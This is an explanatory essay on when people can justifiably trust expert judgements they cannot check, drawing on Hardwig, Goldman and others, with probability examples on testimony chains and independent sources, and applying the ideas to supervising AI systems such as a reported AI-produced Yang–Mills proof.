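# Trusting expert judgements one cannot check, and what this means for overseeing AI systems

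## What does it mean to rely on an argument one cannot check?

Relying on an argument one cannot check means believing its conclusion because someone who understands the argument, or claims to, vouches for it. Nearly everyone does this for nearly everything outside their own work. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought the full list was virtually endless. Philosophers study this reliance as part of the theory of knowledge, but it has also become a practical problem for people who supervise AI systems, because some of those systems now produce work that their supervisors cannot fully check.

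### Four chess players

Suppose a chess grandmaster, playing White, gives up a pawn. A beginner sees that White has one pawn fewer. A club player sees that the missing pawn opens a line for White's rook, and he could explain that to the beginner, but he cannot say whether the open line is worth a pawn. The grandmaster has a fair idea whether it is, because she knows what sort of endgame she is aiming for. A computer engine stronger than any human, after a search far larger than any person could make, ranks a different move higher. When the grandmaster studies the engine's analysis, she understands some of the case for that move and has to take the rest on trust.

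Still, even a beginner can see who won when the game ends in checkmate. The result is a checkable outcome, meaning one that a layperson can see for themselves. But it doesn't establish whether the pawn sacrifice was sound, since White may have won because of the sacrifice or because Black blundered twenty moves later. Results over many games do show who is the stronger player, which is what chess ratings record, but the beginner still can't tell from them whether the sacrifice was a good move.

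In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero that human games did not seem to contain and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Before seeing any of the program's analysis, the four picked AlphaZero's move in between 0% and 38% of the puzzles. After studying its main lines, they matched it in 42% to 58% of new puzzles that drew on the same ideas. All four improved, though one went only from 38% to 44%. With so few players, and different puzzles before and after, the size of the gains means little. The grandmasters' comments on individual positions are more informative. One of them found the same pawn advance as AlphaZero, but then read the continuation and saw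 a queen move that "didn't occur to me", so the player had the right move but only part of the reason for it.

The ladder helps explain the usual terms for this kind of dependence. *Testimony* is what someone tells us, taken as a reason to believe it. If the club player believes the sacrifice was sound because the grandmaster says so, he is relying on testimony. *Deference* is adopting someone's judgement because it is theirs, not because one has assessed the reasons for it. If the club player hears the grandmaster's verdict, then works through the variations at home and comes to agree, he has received testimony without deferring to it.

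*Blind trust* is deference to an expert whose reasons one cannot assess. A beginner who trusts a grandmaster's choice of move trusts blindly in this sense, because the beginner cannot judge the move on its merits. The beginner may still have very good reasons to think the grandmaster reliable, such as having watched her win forty games.

A *trust chain* is a series of people or systems in which each relies on the next for a judgement it cannot fully check. A chess beginner, for example, might ask a club player who has read notes that a grandmaster prepared with an engine. Hardwig describes a chain in which A has good reasons for a claim, C has good reasons to think that A does, and B has good reasons to think that C is right about A. When a patient (B) asks the family doctor (C) to recommend a cardiologist (A), only the cardiologist has examined the evidence.

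In a given field, a *layperson* can assess almost none of the reasons for a claim, a *skilled amateur* can assess some, and an *expert* can assess most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a walker who learns that a plant is Pacific poison oak. In one version the walker is told by Suneet, a local man who knows a little about plants, and in another by Margae, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies that species. The walker is a layperson, Suneet is a skilled amateur, and Margae is an expert.

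These words describe a person's position relative to a field, so the same grandmaster who is an expert in chess is a layperson about her own heart. Fields can also be very narrow. Hardwig discussed a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, all experimentalists. William Bugg, a physicist who took part, said that none of them could have revised the theory in the ways their results might require. Hardwig added that many of them would not even know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

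### Producing, following, assessing, observing

A person who says "I can't check that" may mean that they can't produce the argument, follow it, assess its steps, or observe whether its conclusion came true. All of these differ from not bothering to check. In another of Hardwig's cases, a service-station attendant tells a driver that the oil is fine. The driver could have pulled out the dipstick, but takes the attendant's word to save the trouble.

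Being unable to *produce* an argument is the mildest of the four. Someone stuck on a crossword clue cannot find the answer, but when a friend supplies it, they see at once that it fits both the clue and the crossing letters, so they do not have to trust the friend. One of the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study was in much the same position. The grandmaster chose the natural bishop move, while AlphaZero put the bishop where it would provoke a pawn into advancing and leave a weakness behind. When shown the analysis, the grandmaster saw the point and called AlphaZero's move clever. Sometimes, though, a person lacks equipment and training, and a hint does not help. A layperson in an observatory would not know how to use the instruments, and if they got a result that contradicted the textbooks, they would rightly suspect their own mistake.

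Being unable to *follow* an argument is more serious. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct but could not read the books and articles that support it. He had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that no amount of effort would enable him to understand them. To a listener in this position, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", as the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* puts it. Experts can be in this position too. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays Monash University professor Melissa Lee's account of a colleague who could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. The paper came from a batch of manuscripts that an AI system had largely written.

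People more easily overlook that they cannot *assess* an argument. Hardwig thought he could probably understand a study of how mass media affect voters, including what the researchers did and what they concluded. But he had no training in the methods of social science, so he could not tell whether their methods supported their conclusions. A reader who follows such a study easily can mistake understanding it for having checked it.

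The last inability is being unable to check the conclusion against what happens in the world. A traveller told by a stranger that the hotel is three blocks down the road will see within minutes whether that is true. A patient who takes a tablet every morning to prevent a stroke, and goes ten years without one, still does not know whether the tablet did anything, since there might have been no stroke without it. A trial on thousands of people could settle the matter, but the patient would then be relying on whoever ran the trial.

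Someone who cannot follow an argument usually cannot assess it either. Otherwise, a person can be unable to do some of these things but not others: produce an argument, follow it, assess it, or observe its result. A chess beginner cannot produce, follow or assess the argument for a sacrifice, but can see the result as clearly as a grandmaster can. A patient who is a retired statistician might be able to assess a drug trial in detail, but still cannot observe what the tablet did in his own case.

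### Relying on a tool, trusting a person

A driver relies on a fuel gauge and also on a mechanic. Either can mislead the driver, but only the mechanic's testimony can be insincere, meaning that she does not believe what she says. She may know that the carburettor is fine and still say that it needs rebuilding, because she would be paid for the work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust from mere reliance in terms that go back to the philosopher Annette Baier. To trust people is to rely on them to be both competent at something and willing to do it. Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone. Supervising a person makes the relationship somewhat more like mere reliance. A customer who watches the mechanic and inspects every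 part still relies on her but trusts her less.

When a person testifies, a listener has to judge both whether she knows and whether she is saying what she knows, whereas the user of a tool only has to judge whether it works. Someone who cannot check a claim cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. The speaker's motives matter less among colleagues. Hardwig observed that peers can test an argument on its merits, even if the person offering it is biased or acting in bad faith, while a layperson often has little to go on besides the person. A chess engine is plainly a tool, like an alarm clock, but it is much less clear whether to treat an AI system that gives advice in fluent sentences as a tool or as a person testifying.

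### The likelihood ratio

Someone who cannot check a piece of testimony can use a standard, simple calculation to work out how far it should change their belief. It uses the *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Take the walker again, with invented figures. Going by how common poison oak is on this path, she puts the odds that the shrub in front of her is poison oak at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. These are her prior odds, the odds before she hears any testimony. Then Suneet says that it is poison oak. Suppose that he recognises real poison oak 80% of the time, and mistakes some other shrub for it 10% of the time. His saying so is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying gives her new odds:

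new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 8 = 2, or 2 to 1

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of two in three, about 67%. Counting shrubs gives the same answer. Out of 100 shrubs on the path, 20 are poison oak and 80 are not. Suneet recognizes 16 of the 20 and mistakes 8 of the 80 for poison oak. So 16 of the 24 shrubs he calls poison oak really are.

The strength of Suneet's testimony depends on how often he mislabels harmless shrubs, as well as on his 80% success rate. If he also called 80% of the harmless shrubs poison oak, the ratio would be 1, and his testimony would leave the odds unchanged at 1 to 4. Even with a ratio of 8, his claim could remain improbable if the plant were very rare in the area. With prior odds of 1 to 99, his testimony would raise the probability to only about 7%. Margae's testimony is stronger evidence. If she recognises 99% of poison oak and mistakes 1%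 of other shrubs for it, her ratio is 99, and her testimony raises the walker's probability from 20% to about 96%.

The walker didn't need to know any botany to do this. Her figures were about Suneet and Margae, and she could have roughly estimated them from earlier walks, because she could check whether a rash appeared. When there is never an outcome like this to check, it is much harder to say where the figures would come from.

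### A proof of 1,147 pages

On October 26th 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematicians' sense, meaning that it rests on a consistent footing without simplifying approximations. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof ran to 1,147 pages and came with about a million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI convened five outside physicists to examine the work. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on November 10th they said they were satisfied. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

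A physics student who wants to build on this result could not have produced the proof. She cannot assess it either, because she cannot follow it, and even the five physicists cannot fully follow it. Observation will not help her, because the theory's predictions already agree very accurately with experiment and would still do so if the proof were worthless. She can have a computer check the Lean code, but people have to judge whether the code amounts to the theorem that OpenAI announced, and they disagree. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on the site of Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the official statement of the problem expressly excludes such a weak existence proof unless it comes with further properties. The committee has since released all 1,147 pages. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, dismisses them as "slop" and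 describes the committee's assessment of the Yang–Mills part as mainly a check that the code agrees with the claims in prose.

The student cannot settle that dispute herself. She depends on a trust chain that runs through a committee and a proof assistant to a model that the public cannot use. Does anything in the chain give her a good reason to believe the theorem, and how strong is that reason? Does it matter that the argument came from an AI system rather than a person?

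## Can a belief be justified if the believer cannot assess the reasons for it?

The physics student who wants to build on the Yang–Mills proof cannot assess it, so any good reason she has to believe the theorem must come from what she knows about the people and programs behind it. Hardwig argued that such reasons can be enough to justify a belief, at least where the experts are human.

### Hardwig's argument

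According to Hardwig, a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it. For example, an epidemiologist has evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson has none of it, but knows that the epidemiologist has spent years on the kind of research that produces such evidence. The layperson therefore has good reason to believe that the epidemiologist has good reason to believe the claim, and for Hardwig this gives the layperson good reason to believe it too.

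Hardwig then makes B's position as weak as he can. B has not done the research, and lacks the training to do it and perhaps the talent to be trained. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand how it supports p. Hardwig still calls B's belief rational. He argues that if it were not, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational too, because people in a complex culture know far more between them than any one of them could learn. Each person would also become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew, which Hardwig finds paradoxical.

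This is a good argument against requiring believers to be able to assess the reasons for everything they believe. It does not show that any particular belief held on trust is rational, since that depends on how good B's reasons for relying on A are. Hardwig defined experts by their "sustained, prolonged, and systematic" inquiry, which he thought an outsider could usually recognise, rather than by the truth of their views, which often nobody can determine. But an astrologer who has studied the stars for forty years could also fit this description. Hardwig's answer is that the inquiry must also be of a kind that helps to settle the question, and B has to form a view about that as well.

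### When it is irrational to think for oneself

An obvious reply is that B should learn some epidemiology. Hardwig concluded, however, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. With enough talent and time, a person might avoid depending on any particular expert, but someone who tried to do without experts altogether would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Kant included thinking for oneself among his three rules for avoiding error, and many people regard it as the core of being rational, but Hardwig called this ideal romantic.

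He meant this strictly. A patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading a little about his symptoms. The patient may raise an objection, and his doctor may admit that it is a good one. But only someone with the doctor's training can judge how much the objection matters, so the patient may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to him.

Hardwig allowed one exception, which he thought was often important. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert because she doubts the expert's honesty or is concerned about the expert's interests. The expert may be lying, covering for colleagues, giving in to pressure from others in the field, or refusing to admit a mistake that would damage her reputation. If a scientist paid by a tobacco company says that cigarettes are harmless, a smoker can discount this without knowing any epidemiology. The funding only removes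 a reason for thinking cigarettes safe, and does not show that they are harmful.

If the experts disagree and the layperson cannot tell which of them is best, Hardwig thought the layperson should suspend belief or, if he has to decide, admit that he is deciding on some basis other than reason. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic and looked for evidence that a layperson could use to choose between the experts.

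### Ninety-nine authors

Scientists are in B's position for much of their work. The 99-author paper Hardwig discussed reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, which are very short-lived. Bugg, who explained the experiment to him, estimated that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places looked through 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 charm events.

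One of the five groups put about 60 person-years into analysing a third of the data. At that rate, the whole experiment would have taken a single physicist nearly three centuries. Bugg expected another team to find a considerably better technique within three years, and expected the paper to no longer be of general interest within five.

Even with enough time, most theorists could not have carried out the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment. A few of the people who had worked most closely on the data drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue about the analysis. Hardwig admitted that this was an extreme case, but he thought that authors often do the same thing on a smaller scale when they cite a result in a footnote and build on it without checking it. Scientists are so horrified when they discover a fraud partly because they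 have to acknowledge how much of their own work rests on work they have not verified.

### Who knows the conclusion?

Hardwig described a simplified version of this kind of cooperation with five people, A to E, and used letters to stand for what they know. An invented case about drinking water makes the pattern easier to follow.

| Person | Knows at first hand | Knows through others |
|---|---|---|
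| A, a chemist | m: the water in a certain well contains a given amount of arsenic | |
| B, a geologist | n: the well and the town's taps draw on the same groundwater | |
| C, a toxicologist | if m, then o: drinking the well water for years is harmful | m, from A |
| D, an engineer who knows that the town's treatment works does not remove arsenic | if n and o, then p: drinking the tap water for years is harmful | n, from B, and o, from C |
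| E, a resident | | p, from D |

None of these people has all the evidence for p. The engineer comes closest, but she took the toxicologist's word that the well water is harmful, and the toxicologist took the chemist's word about the arsenic. The engineer therefore depends on a chemist she may never have heard of.

Hardwig offered two answers to the question of whether anyone knows that the tap water is harmful, and left the reader to choose. One is that the engineer and the resident do know it, in which case people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. He tested this answer by imagining that an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, and that he checks that the physicist's credentials are unsurpassed. He asked whether he would then know this, even though he has no idea what a quark is.

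The other answer is that only the community of five knows that the water is harmful. The resident may say "we know" but not "I know". This answer keeps the traditional idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence, but makes the community the knower. Hardwig suspected that philosophers might find this easier to accept. He also noted a bolder option, denying that cooperative science produces knowledge at all, but found it unattractive.

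The resident can leave this question open. To decide whether to go on drinking the water, he needs a good reason to believe the engineer. The community's knowledge doesn't help him unless he also has some reason to think the community knows. On either answer, knowledge requires every step in the chain to be sound. If the toxicologist misread the chemist's units and mistook a harmless trace of arsenic for a dangerous dose, then neither the resident nor the five of them together know that the water is harmful, even if it happens to be harmful for some other reason.

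### Evidence for the claim, or only about the expert?

Hardwig held that when B believes p on A's authority, B's reason is evidence only that A "knows what he's talking about", not evidence for p. He argued that the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's research than before. A chain of people who vouch for one another must also end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish that smoking causes cancer by investigating who believes it.

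This is too strong on the usual probabilistic understanding of evidence. The botanist's word in the poison oak example had a likelihood ratio of 99, so it is evidence about the shrub, just as smoke is evidence of fire even to someone who doesn't know how fires produce smoke. Hardwig also pointed out that B can have good reason to think that A has evidence when there is none. A might have made up the data, for instance. But misleading evidence is still evidence. A positive test is evidence of a disease even if the patient turns out not to have it.

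Hardwig was right, however, that B's reason depends entirely on A's. If another expert has evidence against p, A's data count against that expert's view, and B's confidence in A adds nothing to them. Similarly, if the botanist tells the walker about the shrub and the walker tells ten friends, only one of the twelve believers has examined the leaves. Someone who treated all twelve as separate witnesses would be counting one piece of evidence twelve times. Hardwig thought that most of his conclusions needed only this dependence, however one defines evidence.

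In a later article, Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, although he had said plainly in 1985 that the layperson's belief is justified. Goldman objected that "blind" seems to imply that such reliance cannot be rationally justified, which would bring back much of the scepticism Hardwig wanted to avoid. But a person who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still be able to assess the expert's reliability. Goldman gave the example of a juror who did not see the crime but may be able to find out whether a witness was there and how good her eyesight is.

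Hardwig himself was more pessimistic about what a layperson can find out. He thought he could spot only the more obvious quacks, and that he would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them.

### Does trust need evidence first?

Suppose a stranger at a station tells a traveller that the airport train leaves from platform 4. Most people would go there. Philosophers who follow David Hume think this is reasonable only if the traveller has independent grounds for thinking the stranger is sincere and competent. Those who follow Thomas Reid think the traveller may believe the stranger unless there is some reason not to.

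Tyler Burge took Reid's side in 1993 with his Acceptance Principle. As Graham (2018) states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true, provided that they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. For Burge, an entitlement is a right to believe something even without having a reason for it. He also held that the principle does not rest on experience of how often people tell the truth.

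Burge compared testimony with memory and, as Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, regarded both as purely preservative. When a mathematician on the thirtieth line of a proof remembers the third, her memory keeps that line available with whatever support it had, without adding any. Burge thought that when one person believes another, hearing the words normally does no more than this. Graham doubts Burge's argument that the principle holds independently of experience, but someone could reject that argument and still accept the principle.

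The philosopher Richard Foley defended a view similar to Burge's, and Goldman discusses both. Foley thought that other people's opinions have some authority for us even when we have no special information that they are reliable. He called this authority fundamental, to distinguish it from the authority we give people because we have reasons to think they are well placed to know. He argued that since I trust my own faculties, and other people are much like me, I should extend some of that trust to them. Goldman wonders how this authority can be fundamental if it rests on evidence that other people resemble me.

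Goldman suspects that philosophers adopt these views partly because the alternative looks hopeless, since nobody seems to have checked enough testimony to infer that people are generally reliable. He is not sure that it is hopeless. A small child who hears her mother say something about a cat can see the cat and see that her mother is looking at it too. From many such moments, the child could learn that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know about. Goldman does not press this suggestion hard, because his main point holds either way. What a listener finds out about a speaker can easily outweigh any default reason to believe the speaker. For example, someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears a man nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car, and believes him. If he then opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold, he is no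 longer justified in believing the descriptions.

Even if there is a default entitlement, it does little to help a layperson facing a technical dispute. The physics student has read both that OpenAI's model proved the theorem and that it did not. She cannot believe both claims, and a default entitlement to believe each one does not settle which she should believe. Burge's principle also covers only what the listener understands, so it would not entitle Hardwig to his belief about quarks.

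In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) discusses trust among scientists. He considers the principle that if B knows that A knows p, then B knows p. This follows almost trivially from two common assumptions: whatever people know is true, and people know whatever they can see follows from what they know. B can therefore infer p from the fact that A knows it, without relying on trust. The difficulty is explaining how B could come to know that A knows p. Kappel thinks scientists in a large collaboration often simply believe colleagues in other specialties, without evidence that those colleagues are honest and competent.

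On Kappel's account, such trust can still produce knowledge. Suppose a new doctoral student believes a technician's readings without considering whether he is reliable. She can know what the readings are if he is competent and honest, she would not have believed just anyone, and she would stop believing him if she saw signs that he was making the numbers up. She need not have selected him herself. The laboratory may have done so when it hired him, and she need not know how it chose him.

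Kappel's argument relies on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot give a reason for it. Kappel acknowledges that the theory is controversial. A critic could say that the student either has evidence she hasn't spelled out, such as that laboratories rarely hire incompetent technicians, or is being gullible. The student also could not tell if the technician were a careful cheat, so Kappel's explanation of why trust gives her knowledge in a good laboratory does not help her find out whether hers is good.

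### Autonomy among specialists

Someone may accept that beliefs held on trust can be justified and still feel that people who hold most of their beliefs this way are no longer thinking for themselves. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argued in *The Great Endarkenment* that specialisation has made this problem severe. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, illustrates Millgram's argument with a case for using a certain kind of shielding in nuclear reactors. Its premises come from particle physics, chemists draw the inferences, and the conclusion belongs to nuclear engineering, so no single person controls all the steps.

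Millgram thinks the engineer cannot treat the chemist as a stand-in who reasons as she would, because specialists in different fields have different standards for what counts as a good argument. He remarks in *Are you Serious?* (2018) that an argument a philosopher finds elegant and compelling can strike a historian as circuitous and fragile. He also thinks the engineer cannot pick out a good chemist unless she is already an expert in chemistry.

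Nguyen calls understanding the reasons for one's beliefs direct autonomy, and agrees that nobody can have it for all their beliefs. But he thinks people can be autonomous in other ways, such as by choosing well whom to rely on, which he calls delegational autonomy. A person who has it decides for his own reasons whom to trust, and takes responsibility for the result. The expert need not think as he does. Nguyen is bad at accounting, and trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant thinks differently. The opposite of delegational autonomy is servility, which means accepting people's claims to authority at face value.

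Nguyen suggests that a layperson can choose experts by looking for what he calls a litmus test, a success that non-experts can recognise. Anyone can test a self-described axe-thrower with an axe and a target. Sometimes laypeople can test only the field as a whole. A passenger cannot follow what an aeronautical engineer says, but can see that planes do not generally fall out of the sky. A field with no litmus test may also support a field that has one. Nuclear engineers depend on theoretical physics, so a layperson who sees that their reactors work has some reason to trust the physicists too. Laypeople can also withdraw trust, for example from nutrition science if nutritionists keep reversing their advice.

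Millgram replied that a layperson cannot tell from a working reactor which parts of physics the engineers used. The reactor may be a reason to trust nuclear physicists, but it is less clear that it is a reason to trust string theorists. When something goes wrong, it is just as hard to tell which field was at fault. He proposed looking at several fields that depend on the same source. If they all run into similar problems, the source is the first place to look. This would be a sensible way to monitor a network of disciplines over many years, but a patient could not do it before agreeing to an operation. Nguyen's test also still has some force, since a reactor is more likely to work if the physics behind it is sound, but a working reactor is much weaker evidence about physics that the engineers may never have used.

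A layperson can choose the right expert and still misuse the advice. Nguyen imagines learning an exercise for stiff shoulders from a physical therapist, finding that it works, and teaching it to his friends. He does not know that it only helps people whose shoulders are stiff from hunching over a laptop, or that it makes a rare nerve condition worse. His therapist was competent and her advice was correct, but a friend could still get hurt. Explaining more of her reasoning to him might increase the danger, because he would feel more able to apply it on his own.

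Nguyen takes a remedy from computer programming, where programmers write some parts of their code as black boxes that accept certain inputs, return certain outputs, and hide everything in between. A laboratory with a new blood test for dopamine could publish its method, but researchers in other fields should send in their samples and get back a number with a list of warnings. They would understand less about the test but make fewer mistakes with it. They would also have more attention left for how the fields fit together, which Nguyen counts as a further kind of autonomy. A zoologist who wanted to adapt the test for gorillas could not use it as a black box, and might have to spend months or years learning from the people who developed it.

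## How does trust pass from experts through skilled amateurs to laypeople?

Expert judgements often reach laypeople second or third hand. A cardiologist tells a family doctor that two drugs are safe together, the doctor tells a patient, and the patient tells his brother, who takes the same drugs. Any of them can garble the message, so the brother has less reason to believe it than the doctor had. But the doctor might have caught a mistake by the cardiologist, and was probably better than either brother at choosing a cardiologist.

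### What a chain loses

Take a message that is a plain yes or no, and suppose that each person gets it right with probability r and otherwise reports the opposite. The cardiologist's own judgement counts as the first link. After n links, the chance that the last report is right is

probability right = (1 + (2r − 1)^n) / 2

If r is 0.9, the last report is right 90% of the time after one link, 76% after three and 66% after five.

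The formula comes from adding one more person to the chain. The new report is right if the old one was right and the new person repeats it correctly, or if the old one was wrong and the new person accidentally reverses it. If the old report was right with probability P and the new person repeats it correctly with probability r, the new report is right with probability Pr + (1 − P)(1 − r). Each person therefore multiplies the lead over a coin toss, P − 1/2, by 2r − 1. When r is 0.9, this factor is 0.8, so over five people the lead falls from 50 percentage points to 40, 32, 26, 20 and 16.

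The French mathematician Laplace gave a more pessimistic estimate in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined a story passing through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and put its final probability at less than 1/8. He compared this to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass. His figure, 0.9 to the twentieth power, is the chance that no witness makes a mistake. The formula above gives 51% for the same chain because two mistakes cancel out in a yes-or-no message. If the message is a date or a dose, a second mistake will hardly ever restore the original, so Laplace's figure is about right. Even at 51%, a yes that has come through twenty such people has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

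Real chains break the formula's assumptions in several ways. People repeat some messages more accurately than others. If they repeat simple claims almost perfectly and subtle ones correctly 80% of the time, r might average 0.9, but after five links the simple claims are nearly certain to be right and the subtle ones are right 54% of the time. People also differ in how much error they add, and someone who forwards the cardiologist's letter instead of summarising it adds hardly any.

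The formula also assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally likely, which means the order of people in the chain doesn't matter. When one kind of mistake is more likely, the order can matter a good deal. Imagine two neighbours passing on a warning about the water supply. The alarmist repeats every warning, but also turns one in five all-clears into a warning. The forgetful neighbour never invents a warning, but reports half the warnings he hears as all-clears. If the alarmist speaks last, a warning gets through 60% of the time when the water is bad and 20% of the time when it is fine, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the forgetful neighbour speaks last, the figures are 50% and 10%, and the ratio is 5. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked people about hearsay in which two witnesses of unequal reliability swapped places. Only about 25% correctly judged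 which order gave the stronger evidence, and 49% thought the order made no difference.

*Application of: How Much Evidence Does It Take?* explains how American courts treat hearsay that quotes other hearsay. The lawyer who wants to use it must give a reason to trust each statement separately, and if either reason fails, the court excludes the whole document. A patient cannot be this strict, because he would have to ignore most of what his doctor tells him.

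### Three sources or one

A layperson who hears the same judgement from several people may be able to regain the confidence lost as it passed from person to person. If someone judges correctly 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If three such people reach the same verdict independently, the ratios multiply to 729, which turns even odds into a 99.9% probability that the verdict is right. If two of them copied the third, the combined ratio is only 9 and the probability is 90%.

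Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, derived the same result for honest and dishonest witnesses, and showed that agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Someone draws one ticket from an urn of a thousand, and two witnesses, who each lie half the time, both say it was number 617. The probability that they are right is 99.9%, because two liars would hardly ever pick the same false number. Laplace added that this probability is much lower if the witnesses could have heard each other.

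Goldman worked out exactly when a second believer adds anything. Call the leader X, the follower Y and the claim H. The likelihood ratio of their both believing H is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

×

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

The top fraction measures how strongly X's belief counts as evidence on its own, say 9, and the bottom fraction measures what Y adds. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Such a follower is certain to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong, so the bottom fraction is 1/1 and the product is still 9, even with a thousand followers. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has heard the guru has already counted that reliability.

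Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y doesn't always follow X. Suppose Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. The fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 95% of the time when X is right and 50% of the time when X is wrong, the bottom fraction is 1.9 and the total rises from 9 to about 17, well short of the 81 that two fully independent sources would give. Two sources are fully independent in this sense, called *conditional independence*, when, given the truth about H, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

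Goldman describes two ways Y's belief could be at least partly independent of X's. Y might bypass X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

This makes it hard to settle a dispute by counting the people on each side. If all the witnesses are equally reliable and independent, Laplace's formula lets opposing witnesses cancel, so ten against eight is as strong as two against none. But suppose seven people say a bridge is safe because they have all read one engineer's report, and two engineers who inspected it separately say it is not. If every engineer is right 90% of the time, the seven together give a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the bridge being safe, while the two give a ratio of 81 against. Goldman's example was creationists and evolutionary biologists.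 He assumed that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders, so outnumbering the biologists would not make them more credible.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none, and count their opinions separately until evidence shows otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very commonly share teachers and influences, and that laypeople know this. Goldman seems right, but the layperson must then guess how much to discount the experts' agreement. For example, the five physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof worked as one committee on the same material and issued a joint statement. That statement gives the physics student more evidence than one physicist's word would, but much less than five separate verdicts would. The same difficulty arises when AI models make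 the same errors.

### Information cascades

People can become non-discriminating reflectors even when they all reason well. For example, a hundred doctors might choose between two drugs, one after another. Each has evidence from her own patients that points to the better drug 70% of the time. She can see which drug each earlier doctor chose, but not their patients' results.

The first doctor follows her own evidence and chooses drug A. The second doctor's evidence also favours A, so she chooses it too. If the third doctor's patients did better on B, she has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B, so she sensibly chooses A. The fourth doctor can see that the third would have chosen A regardless, so she learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. From then on everyone chooses A, whatever their own patients show, which economists call an *information cascade*.

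If the first two doctors disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Assuming that a doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own patients' results, the cascade settles on the worse drug about 16% of the time. Even if all hundred doctors prescribe A, only the first two choices depended on anyone's evidence, so the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5. This is weaker evidence than a patient might assume from their agreement. The patient could have learned far more if the doctors had shared their patients' results, or had each written down a choice before looking at the others'.

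### What the middle layer adds

The doctor between the cardiologist and the patient can improve the message as well as degrade it. She could not have reached the cardiologist's verdict herself, but she might know that one of the drugs is dangerous for people with weak kidneys and notice that he has overlooked this. If she accepts 95% of his correct verdicts and only 50% of his mistaken ones, her acceptance multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, just as the critical follower's did. Her rejection multiplies it by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the cardiologist's likelihood ratio of 9 drops to 0.9, which leaves the patient with about the same odds as before he asked anyone.

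She can also judge the cardiologist himself. Goldman draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who uses the term "calibration" for how scientists decide which colleagues to believe. In *direct calibration*, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own on the same subject. In *indirect calibration*, she relies on what people she has already calibrated directly tell her about someone else. Both start from her own opinions about the subject. A skilled amateur has some opinions good enough for this, but a layperson doesn't.

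How much skilled amateurs help depends on how often they are right. Suppose one expert answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 80%, and an amateur rates them by how often they agree with her. If she is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of theirs, she will agree with the better expert on 77% of questions and with the other on 68%. The true gap of 15 points shrinks to 9. If she is right only 55% of the time, it shrinks to 1.5 points, and she would need thousands of questions to detect it. If r is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, the gap is multiplied by 2r − 1, the same factor as in the chain. Her ratings are even less reliable if she shares a mistake with one of the experts, because she will count it in his favour.

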